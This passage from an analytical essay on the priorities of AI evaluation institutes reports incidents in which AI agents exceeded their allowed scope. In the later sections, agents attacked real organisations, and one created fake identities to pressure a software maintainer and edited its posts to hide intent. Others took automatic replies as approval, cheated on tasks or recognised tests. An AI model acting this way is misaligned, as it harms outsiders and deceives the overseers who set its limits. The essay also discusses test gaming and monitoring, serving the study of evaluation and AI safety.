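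A small budget changes the answer again. An institute with 2 units would have nothing left for testing if it did the research, and within a single budget research comes out ahead only at about 5 units or more. The small institute could spend its first year on research, giving up 25.3 that year to earn 31.4 instead of 25.3 in each later one. It would then take just over four years to make up the loss, and few tests last that long, as Zero Energy showed.

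Concentration therefore suits small budgets, but spending adds up over time. An institute that spends 2 units a year will have spent 4 by the end of its second year, which is past the point where it should start on the obscure risk. This assumes that earlier findings still hold. Officials learn little from a hacking score for a model that its maker has since replaced. If findings go out of date within a year, the institute starts again from zero each year and should keep concentrating.

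The units are invented, so nobody can calculate which real budgets count as small. Still, CAISI has far less money than AISI, so it can more easily justify a short list of risks, such as only weapons and hacking. AISI also works on other risks.

Research into new tests may be easiest under the streetlight. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a blog post about scientific research, argues that scientists differ from the drunk because they build technology. Someone who needed night-vision goggles to search a dark park would do better to assemble them under the lamp than in the grass, where the screws could get lost. Work on hacking tests has helped in this way to some extent, by producing the sandboxes that evaluators now need to test other kinds of agent. But the tools have to suit the new problem, and building simulated networks does little to prepare anyone to follow chatbot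 users over a year.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats L as known, but L is a guess for a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers was 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the experts' average, not the possibility that the experts share the same error.

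A large institute can tolerate fairly bad estimates of harm. With 10 units, doubling or halving L for the obscure risk changes the best split by only about 1.2 units. An institute that believed L was 30 when it was really 60 would get 60.7 instead of 61.8. With 2 units, the choice is more sensitive to L. The institute should move some effort to the obscure risk if its L is above about 74 rather than 60, and no survey of experts is precise enough to distinguish those two figures.

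The value of *a*, how readily a risk yields findings, is uncertain too, and evaluators can correct a wrong estimate only by trying to test the risk. Suppose the institute with 10 units chooses its 3.7 and 6.3 split, and *a* for the obscure risk turns out to be 0.02, a fifth of what it assumed. It still gets 40.8, slightly more than the 39.7 from concentrating on the testable risk. A large institute loses little by trying, because its tenth unit on hacking would have added almost nothing.

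These corrections mostly favour spreading the effort, but the calculation also omits something that pushes evaluators to concentrate it. It assumes that they divide a fixed amount of effort between risks once, but in practice findings attract more effort to the same risk. A published result on hacking gives other researchers a baseline and reusable software, and gives newspapers a trend to report, so the next researcher has more reason to study hacking than the last one did.

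### An experiment with hidden gems

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies how information about one option can draw people away from better ones. It is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not put its working papers through peer review. The paper begins with a theory in which everyone behaves rationally.

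Several people each choose twice among projects of low, medium or high value. After the first choice, everyone sees the value of every project that anyone tried. People who choose the same project don't have to share the reward. If nobody knows the projects' values at the start, people try different projects and then all move to the best one they found. Problems arise when everyone learns in advance that a certain project has medium value.

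Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example in which five people choose twice among five projects, each worth 0, 6 or 15 with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. If everyone knows that one project is worth 6, a person who chooses it twice earns 12. Someone who explores alone can expect 3.6 from the first choice and 7.8 from the second, or 11.4 in total, so each person is better off choosing the known project. If nobody had known about that project, everyone would have explored, and each could have expected about 14.6. Knowing about it leaves them worse off because each person ignores the benefit that their own exploring would bring to the others.

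To see whether real people behave like this, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students. Their main test used 120 of them in groups of five, over 480 group rounds in total. In each round the group saw five mountains, each with a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. Players took turns to choose a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and chose again. In some rounds the researchers revealed one gem before play began.

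| Gem revealed at the start | Share of hidden mountains explored | Rounds in which the group found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Topaz | 89.4% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Ruby | 45.3% | 45.5% | 67.6% |
| Diamond | 3.4% | 100% | 98.8% |

Players who were shown a ruby missed the diamond more than half the time. After allowing for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing the ruby reduced exploration by 38.6 percentage points and group earnings by about 5%. It raised earnings from the first choice, so an official who judged the groups at that point would have thought it helped, but it lowered earnings by more on the second choice.

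Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain earned anything from it, revealing a ruby cut exploration by about 20 points and no longer changed earnings. When only the first person earned anything, revealing a ruby made no difference, because players had to spread out anyway.

The same pattern appeared in medical research. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare disorder that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. That gene drew researchers' attention, and nobody identified the actual causal gene until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

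Hoelzemann and colleagues compared nearly 4,800 diseases. Those with a medium lead by 2000 were about 10.5 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and the breakthrough took about 1.7 years longer. The paper's abstract gives 16 points and its introduction gives 2.8 years, neither of which matches the main table, though the direction is the same. Staying with a medium lead would have been justified if it tended to become a breakthrough for a related disease, but they found that this seldom happened. Defenders of narrow AI evaluations, who expect benefits to carry over to other risks, have somewhat better evidence of such carryover, at least for software.

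The experiment applies better to the whole field of AI evaluation than to any one institute. Each member of the international network can use the others' published methods, so each has a reason to work on hacking and hope that someone else will explore more obscure risks. A single institute doesn't have this problem internally, because its director can assign some staff to an obscure risk. The network could similarly assign neglected risks to particular members.

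The result's bearing on the narrow focus depends on whether hacking and weapons are the worst risks, like the diamond in the game, or lesser ones, like the ruby. If they are the worst, publicity about them is useful and neglecting the rest does little harm. The players also knew the odds of finding something better, which evaluators don't. The players' loss in earnings was modest, even though they usually missed the best gem.

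Hoelzemann and colleagues advise public funders to provide "floodlights", broad surveys of a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project. An evaluator could do this by running a few cheap tests on many risks before testing any of them in depth. The researchers also suggest delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is very valuable. That would be bad advice for tests of AI hacking ability, because defenders need early warnings.

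### When the things being tested adapt

In the joke, the keys stay where the drunk dropped them, but *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that what AI evaluators are looking for moves, because AI companies and their models adapt to the tests. The paper starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it, as schools do when they teach to the test.

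Gasser and colleagues think that AI makes the problem worse because test results can feed directly into a model's training, so the system adapts without anyone planning it. Their example of deliberate adaptation is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They argue that a model could learn to do something similar without instructions from its developer. They also mention ordinary contamination, citing OpenAI's admission that several standard benchmarks had become mixed into GPT-4's training data.

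The argument is strongest for public benchmarks. A government institute that keeps its questions private is less exposed, since companies can't train on questions they haven't seen. Models beat Zero Energy the first time it was used, so their success came from skill, not familiarity with the test. But keeping questions private doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, as an agent in AISI's own environment did.

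Companies' incentives are also less clear for dangerous capabilities than for school exams. A high hacking score brings stricter safeguards and attention from governments, which a developer might prefer to avoid, but it is also good publicity for a company that sells security tools. Evaluators therefore can't assume that scores are always too high or always too low, which makes the error hard to correct.

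Adaptation also affects how an institute should divide its effort. Suppose companies respond to hacking tests by making their models safer, which halves the harm from the testable risk, L, from 40 to 20. The institute with 10 units should then cut its effort on that risk from 3.7 units to 2.5. If instead the harm stays the same but models start hiding what they can do, so that *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the institute should raise its effort to 4.3 units, because it needs more work to learn the same amount. In both cases the tests might find fewer dangerous results, so an institute that looked only at its scores could move staff in the wrong direction.

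Gasser and colleagues propose that institutions examine their own tests as closely as they examine AI systems. They recommend using several measures instead of a single score, evaluators with different incentives, and regular independent reviews of whether a test still tracks the risk it stands for. They also want more work on what happens after release, citing a March 2026 NIST report which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped. An institute can make the streetlight mistake even if it has picked the right risk, because models are easiest to test before anyone is using them.

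Their cautionary example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by about two microns. The instruments used to approve the mirror were faulty, and there was no effective independent check. AI evaluators have done better at least once, when institutes in three countries ran the same mathematics test with partly separate code and traced the differences in their scores to software errors.

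A body that spent most of its time evaluating other evaluations would be expensive, and Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions can't work this way. The sunset clauses they propose, under which a benchmark expires unless someone shows that it still works, would cost much less. They would suit the classified hacking benchmark that Trump ordered, since outsiders can't see that test and so can't notice when it stops working.

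## Which serious harms fall outside the narrow focus, and who tests for them?

To divide effort between risks as the search model suggests, an institute needs some idea of how much harm each risk does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives estimates from 272 experts for 24 risks, and no government tests models for several of the gravest.

### What the experts expected by 2030

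The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can change their own. The panel came from 37 countries and answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. They rated only risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

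For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or human rights on a similar scale. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

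| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes (95% interval) | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

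"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, which is close to CAISI's list. The broader "Dangerous capabilities" category covers abilities such as hacking, weapons design, deception, persuasion and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, an accident or an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. So the top of the table supports AISI's range of work better than CAISI's shorter list.

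Competitive dynamics means companies or states racing to release AI systems before they are safe. The experts thought precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from this racing by more than half. They were less hopeful about concentration of power, and one explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The experts gave false information the lowest chance of catastrophe of the five, but rated its average severity almost the same because they expected it to cause a good deal of serious harm below the catastrophic level.

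### How far to trust the ratings

The ranking is weak evidence because only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks on the severity scale, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. Different people also rated different risks, so if specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, a gap between two risks may reflect who rated them. The researchers did ask the whole panel to name its top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth, at 21.6%.

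The percentages are probably too high. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 85% likely. The researchers warn against combining the estimates this way because catastrophes are likely to be correlated, and they didn't ask the experts for a combined estimate. Even with precautions, the experts put no risk below 5%. This may partly reflect the format, since people who have to spread points over five boxes often put a few in each.

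The researchers acknowledge that their experts aren't trained forecasters, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but mostly for far larger disasters. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths.

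The definition of catastrophe is also a problem, because a risk could reach the top level through financial losses alone. The pilot study set the financial threshold at $10 billion, and the researchers raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. A loss of $100 billion is still only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, while a million deaths would be among the worst events of the century.

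The ratings are good enough to show that informed people don't see hacking and weapons as far more serious than all other risks, but not to show that any omitted risk is worse. The researchers also didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk or test for it, so an institute can't decide its staffing from the ratings alone.

### Persuasion can be measured

Evaluators may leave out a harm because nobody can measure it or because nobody has funded the work. Persuasion now seems to be the second kind, since AISI's researchers have measured it with thousands of people. CAISI's remit covers it only as part of foreign influence.

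*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people from a UK panel rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

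| Persuader | Preparation and incentive | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour | 6.9 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 points |
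| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The AI models' advantage came mostly from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than the debaters. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the conditions, the number of claims closely predicted how far people were persuaded, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

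In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect later faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift.

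These experiments give better evidence about harm than most hacking tests because they measure what happened to people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, assigned participants at random and compared the AI with strong human rivals. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few voters will spend 14 minutes with a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign reached one voter in ten and the lasting shift was 1.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale. Repeated conversations might do more, but nobody has tested them at this scale.

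Experiments with thousands of participants are expensive and, like laboratory trials, too slow to repeat for every new model. Hackenburg and colleagues may have found a partial solution. If the number of claims predicts persuasion as well as they report, evaluators could count claims in simulated conversations as a cheap first check, and return to human participants when a model's count jumps. They would need to check periodically that the count still predicted what people did.

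### Other omitted harms

Evaluators can study some omitted harms with similar methods. The persuasion experiments measured both whether models produce false information and whether people believe it. AISI has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, and how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In February 2026 or soon after, it published a way to measure how much models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. Emotional dependence takes longer to study but is also measurable in principle.

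Like concentration of power, competitive dynamics can't be tested in a model, but someone could observe them from outside. An institute that tests models before release knows how many days each company gave it and whether that number is shrinking, which is a rough measure of racing. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If it published the testing time for every model, outsiders could easily follow the trend. Companies might object, and AISI depends on their goodwill.

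An institute that can test for a harm may not keep doing so. None of the 18 posts AISI listed on its blog between 18 June and 26 October 2026 was about persuasion, fraud or emotional dependence. Most were about hacking, agents or testing methods. But a blog is a poor guide to how staff spend their time, and some staff were dealing with an emergency.

### AI agents that attacked real targets

Loss of control is the omission that defenders of the American list will find hardest to justify. It is severe, and the Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals at about 17% without precautions and 9% with them. Until 2026 it was also hard to demonstrate. In December 2025 AISI reported early signs of the abilities involved, but only under tightly controlled conditions, and none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer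 Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from one of its hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards on leading American models hindered their work. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

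AISI had its own incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, and had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

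Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Five other models produced none in the remaining 44 runs.

The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. While trying to find a protected piece of data in the simulated network, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on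 the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also went outside it in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them how to use the internet. OpenAI added that the instructions did list the networks the agents were allowed to attack and name several off-limits systems. A human contractor with the same instructions would probably have understood that strangers' software was off limits too.

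AISI was unsure how far the agent believed that its targets were part of the test. To find out, its researchers built 100 simulated scenarios for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), each with a hacking task and a chance to attack unrelated software. They also replayed the original incident from a summary of the agent's work so far, and edited the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 attacked as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). It often agreed that the attack would do harm and then went ahead.

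Mythos 5's mistakes all involved taking real targets for simulated ones, which let it continue. A confused model should sometimes make the opposite mistake too, so the pattern suggests more than confusion. AISI calls it motivated reasoning.

In a separate replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% rate is much higher than the 9 in 43 from the original test because Anthropic started each replay at a chosen point in the record of the incident, so it measures how likely the model was to attack once it had got that far.

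### A test built from the incident

By September AISI had turned the incident into a test for unreleased models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how an automated auditor simulated the internet, including the developers the model might try to deceive, and could rewind the conversation to correct its mistakes. Most scenarios began with a compaction message, the summary that replaces earlier work when a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once. Such messages had played a part in the July incident. AISI used some scenarios for early testing and the other 90 to measure the model's behaviour, again without the cyber safeguards.

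Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked for permission.

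OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is more favourable, reporting that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI was describing its whole set of alignment tests, while AISI was measuring one serious behaviour in scenarios designed to bring it out. A model could break fewer rules on average and still be more likely to carry out the worst attack when its safeguards are off.

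AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that notices signs of a simulation might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or hold back because it suspects that someone is watching. AISI also says that OpenAI's normal safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. So 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack strangers in ordinary use. The comparison between the three models is more informative, since all of them faced the same test.

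### Did hacking tests find the problem?

Defenders of the narrow focus can claim these incidents as a success for hacking tests. No other kind of government test gave capable agents hard goals, real tools and many hours to work, and a questionnaire about self-control would probably have missed the behaviour. Because AISI ran the test, the public learned about the behaviour from a government that published its own mistakes. If a company's customers had encountered it first, they might have had no security team watching.

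The hacking test itself did not detect the problem, because its score recorded only whether an agent reached the protected data. AISI's general security monitoring noticed it on 28 July, three days after the agents had started, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but an agent that had avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

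AISI also had warnings. On 21 July it reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated, meaning that it took actions that were out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI therefore already knew that agents sometimes ignored the limits of a task, and the Hugging Face breach was public by 23 July. It still allowed internet access in the runs that began two days later, and it has admitted that it did not revisit its judgement of the risk quickly enough as models improved.

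A hacking test exposed the problem by accident, and people working on loss of control then made it measurable. AISI had both hacking specialists and loss-of-control researchers. It had been testing whether models would sabotage safety research, and had tried ten methods of catching models that deliberately underperform. An institute with only hacking specialists could have sealed its test network and gone back to measuring success rates, without asking why the agent had deceived people or whether the next model would do it too. The American list makes that outcome more likely, even though CAISI helped write the October advice on containing agents.

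Adding loss of control to a narrow institute's work therefore takes less effort than adding most omitted harms, because hacking tests already produce the agents, the environments and the records of what happened. But making those tests safer limits what they can reveal. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, as Mathur notes, so the new range could not have shown an agent attacking someone outside the test. The simulated internet fills part of the gap, but it is designed to detect a failure that AISI has already seen. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question".

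### Do other regulators cover the rest?

Defenders of the narrow focus usually reply that other bodies already deal with bias, consumer harm and fraud. Kyle relied on this reply when he left bias to other parts of his department. It is good in principle, because a regulator knows its own subject and can often fine a company or take it to court, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. The Delphi experts held governments, regulators and standards bodies highly responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks, but that doesn't settle which office should do the testing. The reply works only if another body has the duty to act, staff who can test AI systems, and access to the models.

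Discrimination is one such harm. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids employers and service providers to discriminate, whether or not they use software, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces it. But the law mainly applies to the employer that uses a biased tool to screen job applicants, and only indirectly to the company that trained the model inside it. The commission deals with all kinds of discrimination, mostly through legal and policy work, and AI is a small part of its job. It can demand documents from an organisation under investigation, but unlike AISI, it has no public agreements with companies that give it access to models before release. If a new model judged women's applications more harshly than men's, the commission would probably learn of it from complaints, after employers had begun to use it.

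Emotional dependence on chatbots is one harm outside the narrow focus. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which could cover a company that misleads customers about a companion chatbot or designs it in a harmful way. That ban does not require anyone to check a chatbot for dependence before its release. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to answer, but it receives only their own accounts of their tests. The FTC employs mainly lawyers, economists and investigators, and would need psychologists and months of work to run an independent study of users.

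Under this division of labour, somebody can act in both cases once the harm is visible, but nobody outside the company routinely tests for it beforehand.

Britain's approach to fraud shows how the reply could work. AISI's joint team with the Home Office combines responsibility for tackling fraud with testing staff and access to models. AISI has a similar arrangement with government and outside experts on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI tests for these harms because ministers asked it to. For bias, the equality commission could presumably supply realistic job applications and legal expertise for a test that AISI ran in a few days. The commission's staff would never need to handle an unreleased model. The obstacle is more political than technical, since the government has said that AISI will not work on bias.

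### Testing a model apart from its use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, makes a criticism that would apply even if AISI tested for every risk in the Delphi study. *Under the Radar?* (2024), its review of how people evaluate large AI models, argued that testing a model on its own reveals little about whether the products built on it are safe. Safety also depends on who uses the product, for what purpose, and who checks the results. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one of every 500 summaries of patients' records. The errors may do no harm in a hospital where a nurse compares each summary with the original, but they could kill someone in a hospital where nobody has time to check. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference, so the institute wanted governments to combine evaluations with other measures, such as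 monitoring after release.

The strongest reply is that the context in which a model is used protects people only when the user accepts it. A hospital chooses its procedures to avoid harm, but a criminal chooses the setting that makes a model most dangerous, and can strip away a product's safeguards or download an open-weight model that has none. To assess deliberate misuse, evaluators most need to know the worst that skilled users could do with the bare model, and testing it without safeguards is the right way to find out. Thousands of products may use one model, too many to examine individually, but evaluators can warn all of their makers with a single test before release.

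This reply defends tests of weapons and hacking ability, but it does not cover harms to ordinary users, such as dependence, discrimination or bad medical advice, where the typical user matters more than the most determined one. It is incomplete even for misuse, because the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had models that excelled in exams, yet the researchers detected little benefit.

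Loss of control fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument better than defenders of the narrow focus might expect. Mythos 5 attacked a real project when it had an open internet connection, a nearly impossible task, a summary of its own earlier work and no filters. If any of these conditions had been different, the model might have behaved differently. AISI discovered this behaviour because it had put the model into something like a real working environment, which is already a step towards testing it in use. Its researchers could go further by studying the agents that companies now run on their own networks, where the models have real permissions and their supervisors may be busy with something else.
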